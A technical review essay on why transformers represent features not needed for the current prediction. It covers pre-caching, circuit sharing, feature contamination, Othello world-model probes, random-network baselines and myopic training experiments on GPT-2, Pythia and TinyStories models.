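The Majority networks seem to be in this situation. When A is the most frequent token so far, the network should predict A at position 10 but give all three tokens equal probability at position 5, which is in the input phase. To do well at both positions, it has to distinguish the two phases. Yet the probes find the most frequent token even in the input phase, which suggests that the network computes the count in both phases and uses the position to control whether the count affects the prediction. The probes read the vectors after the first layer,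 so the second layer can still leave the count out of the prediction where it doesn't help.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether networks switch off a shared computation where they don't need it. Rofin and colleagues did not vary how easily their networks could distinguish the phases, or how much an unneeded feature would interfere with the rest of the computation. Both would be simple to change in Majority. Random input lengths would make the phases harder to distinguish, because position alone would no longer mark the start of the output. Narrower vectors would leave less room for other features when the count is stored. If the account above is right, the count should fade from the input phase when space is short and the phases are easy to distinguish, and persist otherwise.

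Larger models offer indirect evidence. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, studied which connections between the components of a small version of GPT-2 matter to its answers by estimating how much an answer would change if a connection carried the signal from a different prompt. Many earlier automatic methods added up a connection's scores over all positions, so a positive effect at one position could cancel a negative effect at another. On a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, rankings with and without this cancellation differed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections. Rankings made in the same way from different parts of the data differed on only 3.9%.

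Haklay and colleagues also used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model has to complete with a later year. When they chose connections separately for each position, they reproduced the model's behaviour about as well with orders of magnitude fewer connections than when they chose the same ones for every position. The same weights thus matter a great deal at some positions and hardly at all at others. A head could still compute a feature at every position, even if the answer depends on only one copy. Probes at each position would be needed to tell whether it does.

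A computation can also fail to carry over to a new position because the network wasn't trained there. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. The networks did poorly on longer numbers, although they applied the same weights to them. Sharing weights makes a computation available at every position, but the result may be wrong on inputs unlike those in training. Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks avoid this problem because every sequence has the same length and the networks are trained on all the positions.

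### Circuit sharing between tasks

Cai and colleagues also use the term "circuit sharing", but for the reuse of one circuit in different tasks. They trained networks on addition with up to 16 digits and on two related tasks with up to 32 digits. The related tasks were adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking the places where a carry occurs. The trained networks could often add numbers longer than any in their addition examples, in many cases up to about the length used in the related tasks.

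Long inputs alone were not enough, since addition did not improve at greater lengths when the additional task was merely to copy the first of the two numbers. The benefit also varied considerably between five random starts on the same data. Cai and colleagues found that transfer between tasks correlated with the use of the same attention heads. They call this initial evidence, and the correlation does not establish whether the shared heads cause the transfer.

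Sharing between tasks and sharing between positions can occur separately. A network with different weights at every position could still use the same head at position 20 for both addition and subtraction. A network trained only on Majority has no other task to share with, but it can still carry the most frequent token from position 10 to position 5. Both kinds of sharing can happen at once in a language model. A feature that is useless at one place in a story might come from weights the model needs at other positions in the story, or from weights it needs for computer code.

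## By-products: features built by the answer's own loss, or by no loss

A useless feature can appear in a network without any signal from later predictions or other positions. The loss on the current prediction may produce it, even though an optimal predictor does not need it. Or the feature may come straight from the input, since even an untrained network's vectors contain some information about the input.

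### Features that this network uses anyway

A feature that is useless by Rofin and colleagues' definition may still help the network's current prediction. The loss at the same position can then build the feature by direct learning, which for layer k and position i is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{direct}} = \nabla_\theta L_i - \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{sg}(k,i)}$$

The difference is the part of position i's own gradient that passes through the vector at layer k.

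Rofin and colleagues expect useless features to lack this signal, but that does not follow from the definition. Only measurement can show whether a particular network uses the feature. Their measurements in Othello, covered in the next section, broadly fit their expectation.

In Othello, a network might compute the colours of more discs than it needs because determining which ones it needs would use up layers. It can skip the disc at the edge of a row if a nearer disc already closes the trap, but checking this requires the colours of the nearer discs. In another game the edge disc may be the one that closes the trap, so the network would have to make this check along every line. Computing all the colours in parallel and then applying the rules is simpler, although it produces some colours that turn out not to matter.

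The network may also compute the edge disc's colour because that colour matters at the same turn of other games, which train the same weights. Rofin and colleagues' method counts this as direct learning, because the method sums the gradient over a batch of games and the signal passes through the vector at the same layer and position. Direct learning can therefore produce a feature even in games where the feature is useless.

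Calculations also leave intermediate results behind. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so earlier contents stay unless a later layer cancels them. Wu and colleagues saw this in their sine task, where the network sometimes had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs. After the last of the network's two layers, the residual stream still contained the sine of the current input and many of the raw earlier inputs, none of which belonged in that sum. Only the final conversion to an output filtered them out.

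The sine of the current input was useful after the first layer because later positions could fetch it. No attention follows the last layer, so later positions cannot read the vector there. The same is true in any transformer, so a useless feature in the final layer's output cannot be pre-cached there, even if an earlier layer computed it for later use. It may be left over from that earlier computation or result from shared weights.

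Researchers can test whether the network uses a feature for its current prediction by deleting the feature at that position and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, that is evidence against a non-minimal solution, although a second copy of the information elsewhere could hide the effect. Researchers can also retrain the network in a myopic, untied form. If it learns the feature as well as an ordinary network does, pre-caching and sharing with later positions weren't needed to learn it. In the toy tasks, myopic untied networks learned the feature less well.

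### Breadcrumbs

Apparent preparation for later predictions may also come from features that help the current one, as in Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs hypothesis. Later positions use these features, but the network doesn't need the losses at those positions to learn them.

Suppose a text is about sailing. Storing the topic helps the network predict "harbour" as the next word, and also helps it predict "anchor" twenty words later. The loss on the next word alone would train the network to store the topic. A probe could then use the stored topic to guess words far ahead better than chance, although training never rewarded the network for helping with those words.

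Breadcrumbs in this strict sense help the current prediction, so they cannot explain why the network stores an edge disc's colour when that disc does not affect the current legal moves. But if the network's solution is non-minimal, breadcrumbs can explain why the stored colour is used later. The network might compute every disc's colour as part of its method for the current turn, and attention might fetch the edge disc's colour at the next turn, when it matters. Later use alone is therefore not evidence of pre-caching.

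Myopic training is the natural control because any benefit a myopic network gets from its earlier vectors comes from breadcrumbs. Myopic networks do poorly on the sine task, so breadcrumbs are not enough there. Wu and colleagues treat the answer as depending on both the architecture and the data, so the result for sines does not carry over to language models, whose tests are covered in later sections.

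A model can have a small myopia gap and still do a lot of preparation, so a small gap together with a small local myopia bonus is much better evidence for breadcrumbs than a small gap alone.

### Feature contamination

The explanations so far assume that the feature helps with some prediction. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the loss on the current answer can teach a network a feature that has no bearing on any answer. Zhang and colleagues were studying why image classifiers often fail on pictures unlike those in their training data. They found that a network learned the background even when they constructed data with no spurious correlation between the background and the answer. Such correlations are a common explanation for these failures. For example, if most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the classifier learns to look for grass.

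Each example in their data has a label y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is a sum of many features, each with its own direction $m_j$ at right angles to the others and its own random strength $z_j$ between 0 and 1:

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j\, m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j\, m_j$$

The core features change sign with the label, so they reveal it. The background features have the same distribution under both labels and are independent of the core features, so an optimal classifier can ignore them.

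The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and applies the ReLU function, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network then adds up the results, counting some neurons toward label 1 and the others toward label −1. A neuron's own class is the label it counts toward.

An example changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron is active, meaning that its sum is positive, because ReLU is flat below zero. An example from the neuron's own class moves the weights towards the input, and an example from the other class moves them away from it. While the network still gets most examples wrong or only narrowly right, the average push along background feature j is therefore proportional to

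$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\; z_j\big]$$

Each symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take a background feature with a mean strength of 0.5 and a neuron that is active on 90% of its own class and 10% of the other. The classes are equally common, so 45% of all examples are from the neuron's own class and activate it, and 5% are from the other class and activate it. If the neuron's activity within a class hardly depends on this one feature, which is reasonable when it sums over many, the push is

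$$0.5 \times (0.45 - 0.05) = 0.20$$

A linear neuron, which has no ReLU, responds to every example. Its push is 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.50) = 0, because the two classes cancel.

For a core feature of the same mean strength, the contributions from the two classes add, because the feature changes sign with the label. The ReLU neuron's push is therefore 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.25. In this example, the irrelevant feature gets a push four fifths as strong as the core feature does.

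A background feature that is completely uncorrelated with the label can still enter the weights, but only if its mean is not zero. If its strength were positive and negative equally often, it would average zero within each class, and the push would be about zero however unevenly the neuron responded.

The uneven response comes from training on the core features. Random starting weights make some neurons slightly more active on one class, which we can call the neuron's own class. A neuron active on 55% of its own class and 45% of the other gets a background push of 0.025. But the core features also change the neuron's weights, making it respond more to its own class and less to the other. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a fixed share of the neurons end up active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. The background push in the example then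 approaches 0.25, as strong as the push on the core feature.

The paper's Theorem 4.2 shows that, after enough training steps, a fixed share of the neurons have a combined weight on the background features of the same order as their combined weight on the core features, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Theorem 4.4 replaces ReLU with a linear function and leaves everything else the same. Each neuron's weight on any background feature then stays at most around $1/\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is roughly the size of the random starting weights, so the linear network has learned essentially nothing about the background.

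The ReLU network still classifies examples like those in training almost perfectly. It fails when the background strengths are negative instead of positive, because negative strengths lower the neurons' sums and can switch neurons off, which also discards the core evidence. This complicates the deletion test. If altering a contaminated feature changes the prediction, the network depends on that feature, but the feature may never have improved a prediction. To show that the feature is also useful, researchers would need to retrain the network without access to it and find a higher loss.

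In simulations with 32 core and 32 background features, weights on the background features grew during training in the ReLU network but not in the linear one. Zhang and colleagues then relaxed several assumptions at once by making the label depend non-linearly on the core features, training both layers and their biases, and using AdamW, a common training algorithm that adapts its step sizes. Contamination also appeared with three other activation functions, including GELU, which GPT-2 uses. It even appeared when the network's task was to output the core strengths themselves.

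The test on real pictures is less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues trained one image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and another on the same photographs with a border of brick-red pixels added. The red had no correlation with the labels. Visualisations of what each network's second-to-last layer responded to differed clearly in colour. The researchers judged this by eye, so the test suggests that the second network learned the border colour but does not measure how strongly.

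They also trained networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP, an image model known for its accuracy on unfamiliar pictures. One copy matched its CLIP teacher on ordinary ImageNet photographs (76.3% accuracy against 76.2%), but on five sets of unusual pictures it averaged 41.4% and the teacher 51.5%. Contamination could explain the gap, but so could the teacher's far more varied training data, and the comparison does not separate the two.

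The only evidence on transformers in this work comes from image models. Neurons in every block of a vision transformer responded unevenly to different classes, as the theory requires, but they also did so before training. After the transformer was trained to copy CLIP, neurons in its last block were more selective than those in a random network. These measurements show that the conditions for contamination exist in a transformer, but not how much of what it represents is due to contamination. Language models also differ from these image models in having thousands of possible answers at each position.

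Applying the theory to Othello also faces a more basic obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the background feature is already a direction in the input, so a neuron only has to put weight on it. In Othello, the network has to compute a disc's current colour from who placed the disc and every capture since. Contamination does not explain why a network would do this. It could at most explain why later layers pick up colours that an earlier layer computed for some other reason.

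One could test for contamination by shifting a feature so that its mean is zero and retraining the network. A contaminated feature should then largely disappear from the weights, while a feature the network needs should remain. The shift is easy to make for a coloured border but hard for a disc, whose average depends on the rules of the game.

### What an untrained network already contains

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to name the object in a picture, then fitted a linear probe to its vectors to identify the picture's style, such as photograph or cartoon. The probe was wrong only 1.02% of the time, even though style need not matter for naming the object. The network may not have learned to separate the styles, because photographs and cartoons differ so much in their pixels that a network with random weights might also keep them apart.

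For Othello, Li and colleagues used linear and two-layer probes to compare trained and random networks. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes misclassified when labelling each square black, white or empty. The "trained" network was trained on random legal games.

| Network and probe | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, linear probe | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
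| Trained, linear probe | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| Random weights, two-layer probe | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 |
| Trained, two-layer probe | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Training made a modest difference to the error of the linear probes. Two-layer probes cut that error to a small fraction in the trained network but barely reduced it in the random network. A more powerful probe therefore isn't enough to extract the board by itself, and training must have put the information in the network in a form the probe could use.

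The probes on the random network may also have found hardly anything about colour. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves. A random network gives each move its own random vector, and attention mixes these vectors, so the squares played so far remain readable. About 47% of squares are occupied on average. A probe that identified all of these correctly but assigned their colours at random would be wrong on half of them, or 23.5% of all squares. The random network's probes have a higher error than that.

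The useless features here are the colours of discs on occupied squares, whereas a random network mostly preserves which squares are occupied. The right baseline would therefore be a probe of a random network tested only on occupied squares. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, it should do little better than guessing, so the structure of an untrained network is a poor explanation for why a probe can read disc colours accurately.

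In language models the random baseline is harder to beat. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features without choosing them in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns many directions and rebuilds each of a network's vectors from a few of them, here 32. Researchers then treat each direction as a candidate feature and look for a description of what activates it.

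Heap and colleagues applied the tool to Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. One version had Pythia's weights from before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and either kept or replaced the vectors that represent tokens. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

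A separate language model described each feature from examples, then tried to use the description to tell correctly marked tokens from incorrectly marked ones. Features from the trained and random models scored similarly in many settings, while the noise control was near chance in the largest model. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. A feature with a clear description that predicts its activity may therefore have nothing to do with training.

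Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained models from the random ones, which was whether a feature responded to a single token or to many different ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Features in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Even random weights preserve the identity of the current token, such as "river", so a sparse autoencoder can recover it. A feature that responds to rivers under many names is much harder to obtain without learning.

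Heap and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the readable structure in random networks, but do not decide between them. Language may already consist of many rare properties packed into fewer dimensions, which random weights preserve, or the random network may create or strengthen such structure itself. They also describe earlier work in which trained and random networks differed, including a study of chess models and one of single-layer language models. The baseline therefore depends on the data, the network and the kind of feature, and a result for one combination cannot be assumed to hold for another.

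If a feature can be read much better from the trained network than from the random one, training must have contributed to it. If it can be read equally well from both, training may still have preserved it because the network uses it. The comparison also depends on how the random weights are chosen. On standard measures, the models with random weights matched to the trained ones in mean and variance resembled the trained models more closely than Pythia's own initialization did.

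### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn to compute a feature that the network never represented. Wu and colleagues, citing Hewitt and Liang's 2019 work on control tasks, warn that probe results may be informative only when compared with a reasonable baseline. A control task uses the same network and the same kind of probe but replaces the property being probed with arbitrary labels. To check a probe for parts of speech, for example, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random tag and train the same kind of probe to predict it.

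The network cannot have learned the random tags. If the probe predicts them well in new sentences, it has memorised which tag belongs to which word, and it could have done the same with parts of speech. A probe that does well on the real tags and badly on the random ones is better evidence that the network's vectors contain the grammar. Limiting the probe's size also helps, since a small probe has less room to memorise.

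Control tasks and random networks guard against different errors. A feature could pass the control task because the vectors do contain it, yet have been just as readable before training, like the list of occupied squares in Othello. A powerful probe might also do better on a trained network only because training made the inputs easier for it to use. Both comparisons are needed to support a claim that training produced a feature.

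Wu and colleagues took a more direct precaution in the sine task by choosing a quantity that a linear probe could not compute from the inputs. Where this is possible, it is stronger than a control task, because it mathematically rules out the probe's contribution, which a control task only estimates. Disc colours in Othello offer similar protection because they are generally a non-linear function of the moves, so a linear probe that reads them accurately must rely on a calculation in the network.

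### Features left over from earlier training

A network might also learn a feature because it lowers the loss early in training, then keep the feature after it stops helping. The number of discs on an Othello board is a possible example, since later layers may stop using the count once the network can compute the exact legal moves.

The gradient would not remove the count unless the count interfered with other features, as with an unneeded shared feature. Other updates to the same weights might still disrupt it, or weight decay might gradually erode it. Weight decay affects contamination differently, because the loss keeps pushing the background feature into the weights while weight decay shrinks them. Longer training with weight decay should therefore weaken a leftover like the count more than a contaminated feature, though shared weights could protect either one.

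Neither a random baseline nor a control task can rule out a leftover, because the network did learn it. Deleting it from the finished network would not change the current loss, so the current prediction would seem to have played no part in building it. Researchers would have to save copies of the network throughout training and delete the feature from each. If the feature is a leftover, deleting it should raise the current loss in an early copy but not in the final one.

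Rofin and colleagues' method of tracing the gradient could also reveal such a history. At every training step, it measures how far each part of the gradient moves a feature towards its final form. For a leftover, the direct part should contribute early in training and then fade. The total over the whole run can hide this pattern, since later updates that partly undo the feature are subtracted from the earlier ones that built it. The direct total could therefore be near zero even if the current prediction's loss first built the feature, and only the step-by-step record would show that it had.

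## Which route builds the unneeded squares in an Othello model

Researchers first disagreed about whether Othello networks store the board at all. They now disagree about which parts the networks store well, because later tests showed that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still respond to different boards as if they were the same. Such a network is most likely to leave out discs that do not affect the legal moves.

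### How well the network stores the board

Li and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer separately on 20 million games of random legal moves and on about 110,000 championship games. The model's top choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on championship games. To rule out memorisation, they also removed from the random training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

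Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg report that, in the network trained on random games, the accuracy of linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" rose steadily with depth, from 90.9% at the earliest point they probed to 99.6% near the end. Always guessing the most common state for each square and turn gets 61.8%. They also flipped discs by adding the probe's direction to the network's vectors. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors (missing plus illegal moves) without this edit and 0.10 with it.

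Nanda and colleagues found that the network does not always finish updating its board before it works out the legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* summarises the usual account, in which the board comes first and the moves are worked out from it. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the network's predictions matched the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the predictions were sometimes right before the whole board was, and more often so towards the end of the game. Edits to the board still changed late predictions as intended, so the network was still using it. But a disc whose colour becomes readable only after the predictions are right can hardly have contributed to them in that form.

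Other networks also store the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, read it with a linear probe even from a single-layer transformer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also concluded that these models learn the board. However, accuracy averaged over the whole board does not show whether the errors fall mostly on discs that the current prediction does not need.

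### Tests that look beyond the next move

Checking whether the next move is legal cannot reveal that a useless disc is missing from the model's representation of the board, because the disc's colour does not affect which moves are legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A predictor that always gives every column the same probability has no information about the board, but if the grid has 1,000 rows, it predicts a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

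Their own tests therefore use longer continuations of the game. In the compression test, two different openings lead to the same board. The network generates 30 continuations after one opening, and the researchers check whether it also gives every move in them a probability above 1% when they follow the other opening. A single move that does not meet this threshold counts as a failure.

The distinction test uses openings that lead to different boards, which should allow different continuations. Precision measures how many of the differences that the network finds are real, and recall measures how many of the real differences it finds. In a further exercise, the researchers replaced some of the network's moves with other legal moves and counted the games that it still finished without an illegal move. They applied all of this to the two networks from Li and colleagues:

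| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Games finished legally, 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Rofin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the network's representation of the board is fragile, but only the network trained on championship games failed. The one trained on random games, like theirs, scored almost perfectly.

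Even the championship result may be weaker evidence about the stored board than it seems. That network had seen less than 1% as many games as the other network. It had also learned which moves strong players choose, so it could give a legal blunder a probability below 1% even if every disc on its stored board was correct. Replacing moves at random also leads to boards that strong players rarely reach.

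The other network's success doesn't prove that it stores discs irrelevant to the current prediction either. The network can attend to earlier moves at any turn, so it could work out a disc's colour only when it matters. A test of the network's moves cannot distinguish this from storing the colour all along.

### Boards that allow the same moves

The evidence that Othello networks confuse boards with the same legal moves comes from a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and briefly trained a network to predict the labels from 100 examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels, starting from the same network each time, and compared the resulting predictions on other move sequences. If the network relies on the board, its predictions should always match for two sequences that lead to the same board,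 and match only half the time for sequences that lead to different boards.

Both scores have a maximum of 1. A transformer that first learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for keeping different boards apart. One that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore made the transformer more likely to treat different boards as the same.

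The scores depend heavily on the amount of training. The score for keeping boards apart was 0.36 with 10 labelled examples instead of 100, and 0.85 with 500. A comparison between kinds of board is more informative than the overall level. The transformer scored 0.625 on different boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 on different boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all five architectures they tested, and concluded that the networks group boards by their legal moves.

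This result would be expected if a network represents useless discs weakly, but boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways. All the test sequences came from 210 orderings of ten opening moves. Two boards with the same legal moves are likely to come from similar points in the opening, while boards with different legal moves may be many moves apart. Vafa and colleagues report the comparison only for networks that had learned to predict moves, so their results don't show how large the gap would be without that training. The test also provides no evidence about the middle or end of the game.

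In another experiment, networks were trained to output the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Some of these harmless errors are inevitable, because some discs don't affect which moves are legal. To show that the networks get these discs wrong more often than others, one would have to compare their errors with the same number of errors placed at random.

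Another result from the same work suggests that the network retains a good deal of information about discs that do not affect the legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board. The transformer that had already learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Every disc counts equally in this task, so a network that had kept only the list of legal moves would probably not have gained so much from its earlier training.

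### Tracing the training signal

Rofin and colleagues separated useful discs from useless ones with their test of whether flipping a disc changes the legal moves. They trained a six-layer transformer with vectors of 256 numbers on 5.12 million random games, using each game once. Their linear probes predicted 1 for a disc of the player to move, −1 for an opponent's disc and 0 for an empty square.

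The probes did better on useful squares than on useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. The researchers suggest that the deepest layers depend more on the signal from the current prediction. This makes sense because the deeper a vector lies, the fewer chances later positions have to read it.

The gap may be smaller in larger networks. Nanda and colleagues measured an accuracy of 99.6%, or about one wrong square in every four boards, which leaves little room for useless discs to do much worse. Rofin and colleagues' probes scored lower than those in earlier work. They attribute this to their smaller network and a different scoring method. Their network also saw only about a quarter as many games, so it might have learned the useless discs better with more training.

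To explain the gap, they measured influence, which is how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form over the training run. The calculation is expensive, so they limited it to the 16 squares in the centre of the board and to every fourth turn from the 4th to the 56th. They used the same probe for useful and useless cases of a square. The table gives their 95% confidence intervals, with the midpoint of each in brackets:

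| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 (7.6) | −4.69 to 2.74 (−1.0) |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 (−0.7) | 0.55 to 3.05 (1.8) |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 (8.6) | 2.93 to 9.91 (6.4) |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 (15.6) | 4.42 to 10.07 (7.2) |

Useless squares receive less than half as much combined influence as useful ones because they lack the direct signal. At the midpoints, the combined values differ by 8.4 and the direct values by 8.6. Sharing is also 2.2 higher for useful squares, but pre-caching is 2.5 higher for useless ones, so these two differences roughly cancel. The network still represents useless squares because pre-caching and sharing are both positive for them.

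Rofin and colleagues also claim to show "with statistical significance" that the direct signal causes the grouping of boards by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found. Their measurements fit that explanation, but they concern what a probe can read from one network, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how other networks generalise after more training on random labels. To establish the link firmly, researchers would have to run Vafa and colleagues' labelling test on networks whose training signal they had traced or altered.

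The model could also represent useless discs as a by-product of working out the current answer, which would appear as direct influence. There is no sign of this, since the midpoint for direct learning is slightly negative, but the interval reaches 2.74, above the midpoint for pre-caching. A by-product effect as large as pre-caching is therefore still possible.

In the table, later losses seem to help the model learn a disc's colour when the current prediction does not need it, but not when it does. This is hard to explain, because a disc that matters at this turn will often matter again. Perhaps direct learning brings the feature so close to its final form that later losses can improve it only a little. Rofin and colleagues do not discuss this.

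### Sharing or pre-caching

For useless squares, the interval midpoints are 6.4 for sharing and 1.8 for pre-caching, so sharing looks more than three times as important. The intervals overlap slightly, between 2.93 and 3.05, but that does not rule out a real difference. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 8.3, which excludes zero.

But the estimates come from the same training run and are unlikely to be independent. The combined interval for useless squares is narrower than the intervals for direct learning and sharing, which suggests that the components partly offset each other from one measurement to the next. Rofin and colleagues trained with one random seed, so the intervals cannot include variation between runs. Another run could change the ratio between sharing and pre-caching, or even which is larger.

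The researchers also trained a myopic Othello network, in which later losses could not shape earlier vectors. Probes recovered the board much less accurately from this network than from the ordinary one, which is surprising given the low influence figures for pre-caching. One explanation is that "shared" influence can include pre-caching of the same disc at other positions or layers, so blocking pre-caching would also remove much of what the method counts as sharing.

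The myopic network trained much less stably than the ordinary network and never predicted moves as well. A network that is worse at the game would probably store a worse board whatever the reason, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-caching on useless squares. Probing useful and useless squares separately in both networks would help. If pre-caching matters especially for useless squares, myopic training should widen the gap in probe accuracy between the two kinds.

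Rofin and colleagues do not report training an untied Othello network, which would have one set of weights for the early turns and another for the later ones. They blocked sharing in the Majority task and saw the feature weaken, but in Othello the influence figures are the only evidence for sharing. An untied network could test that explanation if the researchers again measured useful and useless discs separately.

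Sharing may also extend across games. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks trained on a mixture of standard Othello and variants with other rules. Some move sequences are legal in two of these games but lead to different boards and different legal next moves. The best prediction then combines the moves of both games, so a disc that is useless under one set of rules may matter under the other. Editing a network's vectors along the board directions for a variant changed its predictions for standard Othello about as effectively as using the standard directions. The network thus seems to use much the same board representation for both games. It could therefore represent a disc that is useless in one game because that disc helps it predict moves in another.

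The results for individual squares are less clear than the averages. Rofin and colleagues call them "quite noisy" and find that they change over the course of the game. Direct learning generally seems to matter less relative to pre-caching at later turns. One might have expected the opposite, because knowing a disc's colour can help with fewer future predictions as the game nears its end. A possible reason is that most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, as Nanda and colleagues suggest, so the current prediction depends less on colours. Rofin and colleagues say firm conclusions would need more experiments.

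The result is also limited to central squares. Discs there can change colour along lines in any direction, and often do. A disc on the edge can change colour only along that edge, and a disc in a corner can never change. Edge and corner colours may be easier to store, and they may be useless during a different share of the game, so the balance between sharing and pre-caching could be different for them. Rofin and colleagues did not measure it.

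## Whether language models need to prepare for later tokens

The rules of Othello determine which discs the next prediction depends on. Ordinary text has no such rules, so researchers can't sort a language model's features into useful and useless by flipping them one at a time. They have instead measured how much worse a language model predicts when training prevents the losses at later tokens from affecting the vectors at earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues found a small difference, and Rofin and colleagues found a large one.

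### Myopic training in GPT-2 and Pythia

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 from random weights on 4.6 million sequences, each cut to 64 tokens, from MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages. They compared four networks, including an ordinary one, a locally myopic one that uses the ordinary network's frozen vectors at earlier positions, and one that receives only the current token.

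| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic network typically gives the true next token about 11% less probability than the ordinary network. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary network's loss by 2.05. The myopic network achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, using vectors trained only for their own predictions. Wu and colleagues therefore favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis for small language models.

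The gap can be this small even though induction heads need each position to store the token before it. In ordinary text, storing that token usually helps the next prediction, which it did not do in the random input of Conditioned Majority. For example, a network that has just read "York" can predict the next word better if it knows whether the word before was "New". The current loss alone can therefore train the network to store the preceding token, and an induction head can then use it.

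The gap in loss between the ordinary and myopic networks also depends on the position in the sequence. On a 100,000-token sample of books, Wu and colleagues found an average loss of 4.67 for the ordinary network and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic network did better at the start of a sequence, which they attribute to it using all its capacity to predict the next token. It soon fell behind because later predictions can draw on more earlier positions, and it had not been trained to compute anything at those positions for later use. Training on 64 tokens at a time may therefore understate the gap for models that process thousands of tokens, unless the gap levels off.

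To test how the gap depends on model size, Wu and colleagues took eight trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights and trained each further on 10 million sequences from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million weights upwards, the gap grew with model size. Larger models can learn more elaborate circuits, and circuits with several layers of attention often depend on information that earlier positions have prepared. This may outweigh the opposing effect that a model with more layers can compute more at the position that needs the result.

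The Pythia results are harder to interpret than the GPT-2 results because the models had already learned to pre-cache before myopic training began. Myopic training would remove a prepared feature only if it hurt the immediate prediction, so leftover preparation could make the measured gap too small. A large model may also rely on preparation in many places and need a long time to adjust to losing it, which would make the gap too large after a short run. Wu and colleagues also used smaller batches for the larger models, so the largest took about eight times as many training steps as the smallest. Training several sizes from random weights would avoid leftover preparation, but they considered their dataset too small to do this for the larger models.

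Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a position is for predicting the next token. If the Pythia trend is real, making models myopic would reduce predictive accuracy more in large models, which are the ones people most want to understand.

### A larger gap in a smaller network

Rofin and colleagues trained their networks on TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-4 wrote in simple language. They took 64 consecutive tokens from each story, starting at a random point. Over ten random seeds, the loss was 2.53 ± 0.10 with ordinary training and 3.29 ± 0.02 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 means that the myopic networks typically give the true next token less than half the probability that the ordinary networks do.

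| | GPT-2 experiment | TinyStories experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Numbers per vector | 768 | 128 |
| Training steps | about 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per step | 512 | 1,024 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 4 |
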